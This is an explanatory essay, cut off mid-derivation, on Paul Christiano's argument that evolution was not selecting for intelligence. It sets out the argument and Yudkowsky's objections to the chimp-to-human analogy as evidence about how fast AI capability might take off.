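# The argument that evolution was not selecting for intelligence, and what it means for AI takeoff

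## The human jump and the forecast drawn from it

Humans are the only great ape species to have built cities or sent anything into space, and by evolutionary standards they did so quickly. Some people who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) think this suggests that if fairly small changes to an ape's brain had such large effects, fairly small changes to an AI system might too, perhaps with little warning. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, replied with the changing selection pressures argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, named it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano holds that natural selection favored apes for leaving offspring rather than for inventing things, so the human case is a poor guide to a technology whose developers aim directly for capability.

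### The timeline

Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an older ape, and the chimpanzee line has been evolving since the split for as long as the human one. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, but a review, *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes*, lists estimates from 5 million years to more than 10 million. The oldest fossil claimed to belong to the human line, *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* from Chad, is about 7 million years old, which is hard to reconcile with the newest genetic date. This uncertainty matters little to the argument about AI, because even ten million years is short compared with the 500 million or so since the Cambrian period, when most of the main groups of animals first appear as fossils.

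The phrase "from chimps to humans" is still common in the AI literature. It is not very misleading about brain size, because the first members of the human line had brains about as big as a chimpanzee's or slightly smaller. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives a chimpanzee average of 405 millilitres, compared with roughly 300 to 370 for the two earliest species with a measurable skull. The australopiths, upright apes that lived in Africa from about 4.2 million years ago, mostly averaged between 420 and 510. One or more of these species made the first stone tools, some time before 2.8 million years ago, with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. A skull from Kenya dated to 1.9 million years ago held about 750 millilitres. *Homo erectus* in Java and China averaged 959, Neanderthals 1,415, and people today average 1,330, a little over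 three times the chimpanzee average. Specialists disagree about whether this growth was steady or came in bursts.

Brain growth had ended before the events that make the human story look so strange. *Homo sapiens* of the last ice ages had slightly larger brains than people have now, averaging 1,499 millilitres in the same table. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago, and steam-powered industry about 250 years ago. If the human line split from the chimpanzee line six million years ago, farming has existed for only the last 0.2 per cent of the time since, and steam-powered industry for only the last 0.004 per cent.

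"The human jump" covers two different changes. The human brain tripled in size over some three million years, and technology advanced rapidly within the last twelve thousand years, when brains did not grow. Brain growth therefore cannot have been the immediate cause of the technological change. Much of that change must have come from cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. People who argue from the human case to AI do not always say which change they mean.

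### From apes to AI

The inference itself is simple enough to set out as a list.

1. Humans and chimpanzees parted recently, in evolutionary terms, and their brains are alike in most respects.
2. The two species have had vastly different effects on the world.
3. So somewhere on the way from an ape's brain to a human one, fairly small changes in design brought a very large change in effects.
4. AI developers also proceed by changing designs that already exist.
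5. So at some point a fairly small improvement in AI may bring a very large change in effects.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls this the argument from hominid variation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) In the version given by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, the third step is that evolution seems to have hit a sudden increase in the *returns* to intelligence, whether or not intelligence itself rose suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the inference, credits chimpanzees with at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" and less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the environment (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). These figures illustrate the claim and are not measurements.

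Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Yudkowsky as arguing that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four. Yet the first step produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second put one species in charge of the planet. AI developers also keep multiplying the size of their systems (GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as GPT-2), and Yudkowsky worries that most such steps will bring ordinary improvements but one will bring a far greater leap in ability.

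The same essay scales the 500 million years since the Cambrian to the decades since AI research began in the mid-1950s, so that seven million years of evolution correspond to about one year of research. On that scale, an AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee would hardly register in economic statistics, and one with the abilities of a human would follow a year later. Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison forced, and it is, because nothing links the pace of evolution to the pace of AI research. But it does show why anyone who takes the analogy at face value would worry about having too little warning.

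The first premise deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ by only about one per cent on the usual count, but Premack (2007), in *Human and animal cognition*, points to microscopic studies that found structures and wiring unique to the human brain. The human brain is therefore not just a chimpanzee brain made three times larger, and "a small change" may be a poor description of the difference. The second premise is also questionable because it compares species, and no human has ever built a power station in isolation. AI Impacts notes that human success may owe less to cleverer individuals than to cleverer groups, through innovations such as language.

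### What "takeoff" means

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to transformative. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, by Matthew Barnett, collects about a dozen ways writers have used the word. Distinguishing between speed, continuity and the size of the final change removes much of the confusion.

Takeoff speed is measured in calendar time. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from the first roughly human-level system to one far beyond all of humanity combined. He calls a takeoff fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, starts from an earlier point. He estimates that it will take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks,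 weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

A takeoff is continuous if slightly weaker systems with nearly as large effects arrive before the system with huge effects, and discontinuous if the world goes straight from systems with small effects to one with huge effects. AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of past progress, so an advance that delivers what the earlier trend would have taken ten years to deliver is a ten-year discontinuity. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, points out that a continuous takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only a little higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

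The size of the final change is also a separate question from whether the change was continuous. AI Impacts estimates that the rating of the best chess programs jumped in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of progress, but this didn't change the world outside computer chess. Britain's industrial revolution changed nearly everything about how people live, yet a graph of British output over the centuries shows a smooth curve. Nobody disputes that the human change was large, and the argument is over whether it was continuous and what the human record implies about the continuity of AI progress.

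Christiano proposed an economic test for whether a takeoff is slow or fast. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should also come before the first two-year doubling. A takeoff is fast if the first one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Barnett adds a third case, "no takeoff," in which output never doubles within a year.

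The word "slow" is very misleading here. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year, while a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano's list of past doublings in *Hyperbolic growth* begins with one that took a thousand years, and the shortest took the fifteen years ending in 1975, when growth was just under 5 per cent a year. His slow takeoff would pass through a phase about four times as fast as the fastest growth on that list, and then speed up. Ngo observes that even this is much faster than any mainstream forecast, and thinks it more useful to compare both men's scenarios with mainstream views than with each other. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano is not firmly convinced that takeoff will be smooth,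 and Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The test has a weakness too, because output can lag behind technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves steadily but makes up a tiny share of total output until very late. World output would then go straight from ordinary growth to doubling in a year, and the test would classify the takeoff as fast even though the technology had improved smoothly. Yudkowsky expects something similar because he thinks regulators will keep useful but imperfect systems out of most of the economy.

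### Fitness, selection pressure and target of optimisation

In the evolutionary half of the argument, fitness means an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Natural selection favours strength, health and cleverness only so far as they increase fitness. Suppose that in a meadow, dandelions with tall stalks scatter their seed further and so leave more descendants. If somebody then starts mowing the meadow every week, the mower cuts off the tall flower heads before they seed but passes over the short ones, and after some years the dandelions are short.

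Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait affect fitness in a given environment. The pressure on height favoured tall plants until the mower reversed it. Petal colour didn't affect which plants the mower cut, so the mower put no new pressure on colour.

The target of optimisation is the measure by which a process keeps or discards variants. In both the meadow and the lawn, that measure was fitness, because the plants that remained were the offspring of plants that had managed to seed. The target stayed the same even though the pressure on height changed. A gardener who wanted short dandelions and sowed seed only from the shortest each year would have introduced a different target, height itself. Natural selection has no aims, so "target" does not imply intention there. When Christiano writes that evolution changes what it is optimising for, he means, in these terms, that the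 pressures on particular skills change while fitness remains the target.

AI development has targets at more than one level. A training algorithm adjusts a model to improve a numerical score. Developers then decide which models and methods to keep, mostly by how useful they are. The score may be a good or bad measure of usefulness.

### Two explanations of the jump

The selection-shift explanation is that human capability rose abruptly because selection began to favour it. For most of ape history, being slightly better at making tools or learning from each other brought little advantage, so selection did little to improve those skills, even where improvement would have been easy. Later, in the human line, these skills became more advantageous, and the easy improvements followed quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that spends years designing better products without a sales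 department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions, and an outsider might think the company had suddenly become far more capable. On this account, if selection had favoured toolmaking and learning all along, capability would have risen fairly steadily over a long period.

According to the threshold explanation, human capability rose abruptly because small design changes bring large gains past a certain point, whatever selection favours. Yudkowsky argues that the mental abilities selection improved for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans were general enough to design a nuclear plant, with much more knowledge but no new kind of brain. Apes just short of that generality do not get a tenth of the way there. He compares this to the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were not simply 80 per cent slower than their first successful aeroplane. If minds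 are like this, developers who aim directly at capability could still cross a threshold, and the systems just before it might give little sign of the coming jump.

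## The argument that selection was not aimed at intelligence

In *Takeoff speeds*, published on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018, Christiano argues that takeoff will probably be continuous. He regards the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans as the best argument against his view. If evolution had mainly been selecting for skill with technology, he grants, the threefold difference in brain size would suggest that tripling an AI system's computing power and adding a little fine-tuning could make it radically more powerful. He replies that evolution was not mainly selecting for that skill. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology, he argues, because nothing in their history favoured being good at it, rather than because selection for it kept failing until humans appeared.

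### The premises

Christiano makes the case in a few paragraphs, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, and he doesn't number his steps. They amount to six premises:

1. Selection among chimpanzees did not mainly favour making technology, doing science or building up culture.
2. The returns to a skill can change quickly as a creature and its environment change.
3. Natural selection cannot look ahead to the skills that will matter to an animal's distant descendants.
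4. Natural selection acts on individuals more than on groups, although much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups.
5. A measure under optimisation tends to move steadily, while other measures can leap.
6. AI developers optimise for usefulness and will go on doing so.

Christiano concludes that the human jump is weak evidence about whether the usefulness of AI will jump, and that steady progress is more likely. Premises 1 to 4 are about biology and premise 6 is about engineering. Premise 5 has to hold in both, because he uses it to explain how human power over the world could jump while fitness did not, and to predict that the usefulness of AI will not jump.

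Christiano accepts that some of what helps a chimpanzee leave offspring also helps a human do science, since otherwise evolution would never have arrived at humans. But he thinks the overlap is small enough that simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at designing tools or learning from other chimpanzees, and that selection could have passed over those changes for a very long time. His argument therefore depends on small changes in design being able to bring large gains in capability, but he disputes that AI developers would leave such changes unmade for as long.

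For instance, an ape that learns quickly by copying its neighbours gains little if they know only what it would have worked out alone, but much more once they know how to make a good cutting edge. Christiano thinks that AI development as a whole will see no comparable shift in what developers favour. He grants that something similar often happens within a single training run, where stochastic gradient descent (the standard training algorithm) may start to improve a skill it had not been improving before. His prediction of steady progress therefore applies to the whole field, and a single model could still improve abruptly.

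The premises about foresight and groups answer an obvious objection, which is that evolution always selects for fitness and humans have taken over the world, so evolution was selecting for human intelligence all along. Christiano replies that a trait spreads because of what it does for its bearers' offspring now. An ape with a slight gift for science has no reproductive advantage from the rockets its descendants might build. And if a clever human teaches the neighbours something useful, the group gains a lot but the teacher gains very little. Christiano writes that individuals "barely benefit at all from passing knowledge on to the next generation". This is too strong, because parents teach their own children, whose survival counts directly towards the parents' fitness. But his argument only requires the benefit to the teacher to be much smaller than the benefit to the group.

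The premise about measures is the hardest to check, because there is no obvious record against which to test its biological half, the claim that fitness itself moved smoothly while humans took over. Fitness is mostly relative to competitors. In any population of stable size, the average couple raises about two surviving children, whether they are apes or humans, so there is no curve of ape fitness on which to look for a jump. The technological half is easier to check. A measure that nobody is optimising could leap. If a car maker that cares only about running costs switches from petrol engines to electric motors, running costs fall a little, but the noise of the car falls abruptly. Christiano thinks this sort of thing happens all the time, and the history of technology can show whether the measures that engineers do work on move more steadily.

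In a shorter version of the argument on Facebook, Christiano said he expects the last AI system before general intelligence to look nothing like a chimpanzee, because developers will have been optimising for usefulness all along. He thought that in the world of 2018, such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. He agreed that if the system were like a chimpanzee, it wouldn't be very useful, and takeoff would probably be fast.

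### Forerunners in the 2008 debate

Parts of this reasoning are older than *Takeoff speeds*, and Yudkowsky gave one of the clearest early statements of it. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly, a prospect called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

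Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched life evolve but have never seen an intelligent creature. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with the new "hominids", so if hominids can trade ideas, chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good at it. The believer is sure that this is wrong but can only list possible reasons. Perhaps learning during childhood compounds, or thinking has a critical threshold. Perhaps the hominids have started down a steep slope in the landscape of possible genes that chimpanzees haven't reached. The believer adds that all of these might be true and multiply one another's effects.

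A commenter under the dialogue offered a reason that doesn't depend on how brains work. Useful genes rarely cross between species, so proto-humans' innovations could spread only as humans spread. Inventions within the human world also spread by imitation. In one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson similarly argues that farming and industry left a much smaller gap between winners and losers than some earlier innovations had, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may therefore reflect a barrier to copying that AI companies don't face to the same degree, even if selection had favoured intelligence from the start.

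In *Hard takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the difference between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence. He hedged because the two lines separated long enough ago for much complex adaptation, so the human advantage might be the sum of many changes. He also conceded that the lesson might not apply to AI, since programmers, not evolution, would build it.

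He then asked what the decisive change in the human line could have been. If it was a change in motivation, with more curious individuals using the same brainpower in new ways, he would not expect the jump to appear in the development of AI, and he would expect early AI to be more effective than human evolution would suggest. Yudkowsky gave the idea only one sentence, but Christiano reached a very similar conclusion ten years later. Yudkowsky was thinking of what individual hominids were curious about and Christiano of what selection favoured, but on both accounts hominids had a good deal of latent ability before anything directed it at technology.

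*Hard takeoff* also assumes that selection pressure on hominid brains was constant, but by 2013 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. *New report*, which summarises his technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, includes the question of what human evolution shows about the returns to intelligence, given that selection pressures were probably increasing. The change matters because accelerating improvement in brains under constant pressure would mean that further improvements were getting easier to find, whereas rising pressure alone might explain the acceleration. Rising pressure for intelligence is a mild version of the selection shift that Christiano later proposed.

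### Less search and smoother progress

Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, and Bostrom use the same biological premise for a different purpose in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They examine an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers will probably be able to produce it too, and before long.

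Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution. They start from about 10¹⁹ living insects, give each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to include other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS, a measure of computing speed) in a very simple model and about 1.2 million in a realistic one. More abstract and more detailed models extend the range at both ends. They estimate that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. (Multiplying out their inputs gives a lower end nearer 10³⁴, which doesn't affect the argument.) The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS.

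Engineers wouldn't need all of this, because only a small part of selection on Earth was for intelligence. Much of it went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. Even where cleverness helped an animal, a better brain could use more energy or take longer to mature, and in a deadly environment the animal might die before it benefited from what it learned. Developers who select for intelligence directly can avoid these inefficiencies. Shulman and Bostrom think this would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25. The gap to close is at least 15 orders of magnitude, so whether rerunning evolution is feasible depends on the size of that reduction.

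Their list also includes efficiency gains that don't depend on what evolution was selecting for. Natural selection keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck on designs that are better than similar ones but much worse than some very different ones. An engineer could do better on both counts even if evolution had been selecting for intelligence. Only the gains from changing what is selected for are relevant to Christiano's argument.

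The premise that evolution was not aiming at intelligence supports two conclusions. Shulman and Bostrom infer that AI may arrive with much less search than evolution needed, and Christiano infers that AI may arrive more smoothly than human intelligence did. Neither conclusion implies the other. If minds do have a sharp threshold, developers who aim straight at intelligence might cross it after a tiny fraction of evolution's search, and the jump would come sooner but be just as abrupt. If AI instead improves in small, even steps, but each step takes so much computation that the total matches what evolution used, progress would be smooth but very slow.

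Each conclusion needs an extra premise. Engineers can save on search only if they can test for intelligence efficiently, and progress will be smooth only if each partial success makes the system somewhat more useful. Shulman and Bostrom say that engineers could provide a smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests, which nature did not. If developers can build one, and if a system that passes half the tests is useful in practice, both conclusions seem sound. Christiano seems to accept both, since he has also argued that reasoning appears much earlier in AI systems if developers optimise for it.

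Most of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* is about a difficulty that both conclusions face. Anyone who asks whether intelligence evolved on their planet will find that it did, however unlikely this was. Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case in which human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. People on that planet would look back on a history much like ours and might wrongly conclude that intelligence would easily evolve again. This case would also count against Christiano's conclusion, because by definition it has no smooth path of small improvements leading to a human mind. Shulman and Bostrom find that the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways intelligence could be exceedingly hard to evolve, but not the general possibility.

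### "Wasn't trying"

Talk of what evolution was "trying" to do has caused much confusion. Ngo took Christiano to mean that evolution produced a jump because it was dumb in certain ways, and added that AI developers might produce one because they are too, for instance if they take a long time to notice a big breakthrough. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that the argument is that evolution "wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". He would rather drop words like "trying" and ask only what selection favours. He argues that evolution did not select for intelligence or early forms of culture, and that AI developers will. He would still expect a continuous takeoff if developers were as poor at optimising as evolution is, provided they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

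Shah illustrates this by imagining that he wants to become a great physicist. He studies physics and picks up a fairly high-level understanding of mathematics along the way. Later he takes up abstract algebra because he wants to do research in general relativity, and his practice in physics helps him learn it much faster than a typical beginner. A graph of his skill at algebra would show a sharp jump, while a graph of his skill at physics would show nothing special. If he had begun with algebra, the algebra graph wouldn't have jumped either. Shah thinks it would be odd to attribute the jump to an oversight, since he was not originally trying to learn algebra.

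Ngo replied that culture is eventually very useful for fitness, so one could just as well describe evolution as pursuing fitness badly. Shah agreed that this description isn't wrong, but he didn't think it helped make predictions. He also admitted that his example overstates the case, because it is far more reasonable to say that evolution always optimises for fitness than that he always optimises for algebra.

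How the jump is described affects which question to ask about AI developers. If it is blamed on evolution's incompetence, the question is how competent developers are, and scientists have often overlooked things for a long time. Blaming it on what evolution was selecting for raises the question of whether developers are selecting for the abilities that end up mattering. Shah places the burden of proof on this second point, and would find a jump in AI much more believable if Ngo could show that developers are not selecting for intelligence.

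The physicist's jump was still real, and anyone who had followed only his algebra would have had no warning of it. The same could happen with AI if developers spend years improving one set of abilities and a different set turns out to transform the world. Christiano's premise that developers optimise for usefulness is meant to rule this out, so his argument depends heavily on how closely the things developers measure track the things that matter.

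Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which breeders start with monkeys and, in every generation, keep the ones that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until they produce one. He asked whether the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than that of human ancestors. Shah thinks it would, as long as the breeders can reward early signs of intelligence and culture, and Ngo expects Christiano to agree. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that it would look much like the human case. Shah then asked whether a monkey with a mutation for a little culture would have more children as a result. If it wouldn't, natural selection and the breeders would favour different monkeys from the first generation, as the argument requires.

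### How far the jump can move an opinion

Christiano also puts his argument in terms of probability. The difference between chimpanzees and humans looks nothing like the usual pattern of technological progress. He thinks the difference between what evolution optimised and what people optimise explains this more simply than the idea that intelligence is very unlike other technologies. He adds, without working it out, that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the jump about the nature of intelligence.

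The derivation is short. Let A be the hypothesis that intelligence is inherently abrupt, as the threshold explanation has it. Let J be the human jump. Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, can be written in terms of odds:

odds of A given J = prior odds of A × P(J if A is true) / P(J if A is false)

A shift in selection could have caused the jump even if A is false, so P(J if A is false) cannot be very small. If the shift has a prior probability of s and would have made the jump certain, this probability is at least s. Since P(J if A is true) is at most 1, the jump can multiply the odds of A by at most 1/s.

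Someone who initially gives A a probability of 20 per cent has odds of 1 to 4. If s is 0.5, the jump can at most double those odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33 per cent. If s is 0.1, it can multiply them by up to ten, to 10 to 4, or 71 per cent. Reaching even odds would mean multiplying them by four, which is possible only if s is 0.25 or less. So the bound limits the update substantially for anyone who already found the selection-shift story fairly likely, but hardly limits it for those who thought the story very unlikely.

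The calculation depends on several assumptions. Strictly, s is the probability of a selection shift *if A is false*, which equals the plain prior only if the two questions are independent. The calculation also assumes that the shift fully explains the jump. If a shift with a prior of 0.5 would have produced a jump this large only half the time, the limit on the factor rises from two to four, and the 20 per cent could become 50. The result also depends on how J is described. A shift in selection may well account for apes that suddenly got better at toolmaking and teaching. It's less clear that it accounts for brains that could go on to do nuclear physics, which is the starting point of Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano.

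A more awkward assumption is that s is a prior, the probability one would have given the story before learning that humans had taken over the world. Everyone who estimates s already knows that they did. Christiano knew about the jump when he devised his explanation, and explanations devised to fit a known fact tend to seem more likely than they would have beforehand. The appropriate value of s may therefore be quite a bit lower than the one that comes to mind.

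However, 1/s is only an upper bound. It assumes that if intelligence were inherently abrupt, a jump like the human one would have been certain, though apes might instead have stayed below the threshold for another ten million years. It also ignores other ways the jump could have happened without A, such as the barrier between species. Both considerations weaken the jump as evidence.

However, the bound is not evidence for smooth progress. A successful explanation of the jump only removes a reason to expect abruptness, so Christiano's positive case for steady progress has to come from his premises about engineering. Ngo made a similar point when a reader asked why his criticisms of Christiano had changed his own mind so little. He described a general argument that AI will improve itself very fast, which the human example supports. Christiano's argument rebuts that support, and Ngo's post answers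 the rebuttal. Ngo thought that an argument at this fourth level could do little to change anyone's view of the original claim.

### Reception in 2018

Christiano shared the post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI safety write, and the part about chimpanzees immediately drew attention. One reader said it had moved them towards expecting a continuous takeoff more than anything else in the post, because they had never noticed how little chimpanzees were optimised for general intelligence. Curators featured the post, partly because the chimpanzee argument seemed to have surprised so many people. Someone who later nominated the post as one of the best of its period called its arguments among the most important conceptual progress in AI safety in several years. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early response, also singled out Christiano's treatment of evolution as an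 interesting development.

One reader called the section on humans and chimpanzees confusing and unconvincing. Another became less inclined to expect a continuous takeoff, because they already knew Christiano's position and had expected a careful defence of it to be more persuasive. Christiano took this well, and said that people who already know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments.

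One reader questioned the argument by comparing humans with each other instead of with chimpanzees. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain about the same size as anyone else's, but he was vastly better than the average person at creating technology. He and the average person belong to the same species and share the same history of selection, so a shift in selection between apes and humans can't explain the difference. Christiano replied that his argument still applies but is a bit weaker, because evolution has come closer to optimising humans for technical ability than it did with chimpanzees.

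Christiano then tried to estimate the size of the gap in engineering terms. From the results of a half-marathon, he found that a runner four standard deviations above average would be about 50 per cent faster. He then used the land speed record to see how long engineers take to make an improvement of that size, and found that each 50 per cent increase had taken about eight years. Information technology improves roughly ten times as fast as heavy industry, so on this very loose analogy AI might go from the level of an ordinary person to that of von Neumann in less than ten months. Christiano admitted that this seemed to undermine his own point, and added that he no longer thought the analogy was very good.

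These comments come from only a few people who chose to write them, so they can't show how many minds the post changed. When Ngo examined the argument, he described it as influential but was disappointed by how little engagement it had received. He thought it was a plausible consideration but "far from fully convincing".

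## The objection that the jump still shows what small changes can do

In his response to *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky argues that the jump is informative even if evolution was selecting for something other than technology, which he doesn't dispute (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Some fairly small change turned an ape's brain into one that could learn physics. If such a change is possible, AI developers might also come across one, whatever natural selection happened to favour.

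### Few genes, many abilities

Yudkowsky starts from his example of the nuclear plant, which takes nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and an understanding of heat to build. Our ancestors practised none of these, so selection cannot have fitted the human brain to them one at a time. The brain it produced must already have been general enough to cover them. The knowledge people added later didn't have to wait for genes to spread, so it could arrive very quickly.

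Yudkowsky continues that natural selection works by adding genes, and that it could not add many in the time available. The genes an ape already has are there because they helped apes live as apes. He concludes that there must be some way to add a modest number of genes to an ape and open up a great many fields at once. In his words, there are places in the space of possible designs where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

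He gives one example of what the addition might have been. In his example, chimpanzees already have perception that imagination can steer, a stock of concepts, a memory for events and a memory for skills, and adding some capacity for reflection produces a human. An AI built on the same plan could grow a hundred times larger with a hundred times as many processors, which no hominid could do.

Christiano agrees with more of this than the tone of the exchange suggests, since his own argument also depends on small design changes bringing large gains. The two men disagree about when a search that aims at capability would find such a change. It may add only a little if developers find it early, while the rest of the system is still crude, but an enormous amount if they find it late, when the system is already powerful in other ways.

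Yudkowsky's reasoning raises a difficulty for Christiano that the selection-shift explanation doesn't fully answer. Even after the shift, selection favoured things like toolmaking and learning from others. Humans became capable of nuclear engineering even though selection never favoured it. Developers working on one kind of usefulness could likewise end up with a system that is good at something nobody was measuring.

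But "not too many genes" is vague. One per cent of a genome of three billion letters is thirty million letters, and nobody can say offhand how few matter. It's also doubtful that humans took up many new fields at once, since farming and metallurgy came long after brains had stopped growing and owed much to cumulative culture. A small change that let apes accumulate knowledge would have been very important, but it would not have made any individual ape able to do physics.

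### The demand for a curve

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's reply relies mainly on an argument from ignorance. As he reads it, Christiano argues that circumstances were different when humans evolved, so the jump may not happen again and we can go back to assuming that progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky objects that this assumption needs its own evidence, because different circumstances could make progress smoother or more abrupt, and the difference doesn't show which.

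Yudkowsky is also unpersuaded by the claim that the prior probability of a selection shift limits what anyone can learn from the jump. He says that theories that explain away the few awkward pieces of data often don't have very high priors. In terms of the bound derived above, he thinks *s* is small, which leaves room for a large update.

Yudkowsky wants an explicit curve instead. Effort goes into a design, the design yields some level of cognitive ability, and that ability has some effect on the world. Each step has its own curve relating input to output, and the curves combine. He thinks an adequate reply would describe the component curves for hominids, then show how they combine differently when engineers do the work. Christiano says only that the final output should move steadily if people optimise for it. Yudkowsky asks whether his demand for rigour is unfair, but says he had tried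 to meet the same standard himself.

Christiano complains in return that Yudkowsky's view predicts almost nothing before the end. If a single AI system could leap from harmless to world-changing, Christiano argues, there should also be commercial products that leap from worthless to hugely valuable. Yudkowsky doesn't think this follows, partly because regulation keeps many useful things off the market. Christiano then asked whether graphs of AI performance against model size would look distinctive near the threshold. Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't much contradict his view if the decisive system made no great leap on existing tasks, but generalised to some less popular tasks and then improved much faster on those. AI may well develop that way, but this answer makes his position very hard to test with the measurements people were taking.

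### What the hominid record implies about returns

Yudkowsky tried to argue from curves in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The report is about the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much ability a mind gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. Self-improvement soon stalls if each round brings much less than the last, but it could accelerate if returns hold up.

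Yudkowsky uses the hominid record as evidence against quickly diminishing returns. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and us. If each further improvement had been ten times as hard to find, the later interval should have been far longer than the earlier one. He anticipates the objection that he has merely picked three named fossils, which needn't mark equal steps in ability. He replies that across the whole collection of evidence, including tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, progress looks either roughly linear or somewhat faster than linear, though he admits this is hard to quantify.

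Brain size provides similar evidence, but Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and humans must lie in how the brain works. If quadrupling an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, he thinks evolution would have done it much sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Larger brains are then a sign that improvements in wiring kept making extra brain tissue more worthwhile. The record does rule out the extreme possibility that better minds always need exponentially more hardware, since humans didn't need brains a hundred times the size of an ape's.

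Yudkowsky also argues that if the returns on intelligence had diminished, other species should have been catching up. While our ancestors were developing grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to develop a simple language of words without it. He compares intelligence with poison, which millions of species use but none has monopolised.

This seems to me the weakest part of his case, or at least the part that Christiano's argument damages most. Yudkowsky assumes that chimpanzees were under the same selection pressures as our ancestors. If selection never favoured language in chimpanzees, they wouldn't have caught up however easy the later steps were. Our ancestors also had close competitors, such as the Neanderthals, whose brains were slightly larger than ours. The present gap between humans and every other animal is partly due to those competitors' extinction.

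### How the 2013 report handles rising selection

Yudkowsky considered an explanation close to Christiano's five years before Christiano published it. If selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, the short final stretch of human evolution would contain a great deal of selection. Returns to selection might then have been falling steeply even though progress per million years was not falling steeply.

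He thinks selection on hominid brains almost certainly intensified. A species can undergo only so much selection in total, but that selection can concentrate on one trait. Brains are more likely to decide a contest between two humans than one between two scorpions, and this became more true as hominids did more with their brains.

Yet the human brain still looks mostly like an enlarged ape brain, and Yudkowsky explains this by the order in which genes have to spread. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, then A must become common before selection can strongly favor B. If gene C depends on both, then both must become common first. Stronger selection can speed up each step and spread more independent genes at the same time, but genes that depend on others must still spread after them.

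His other argument is mathematical. Suppose that a new mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* (a different *s* from the prior in the last section) in a population of *N*. Standard results in population genetics give approximately

probability that the mutation spreads to everyone = 2*s*

generations it needs to do so = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

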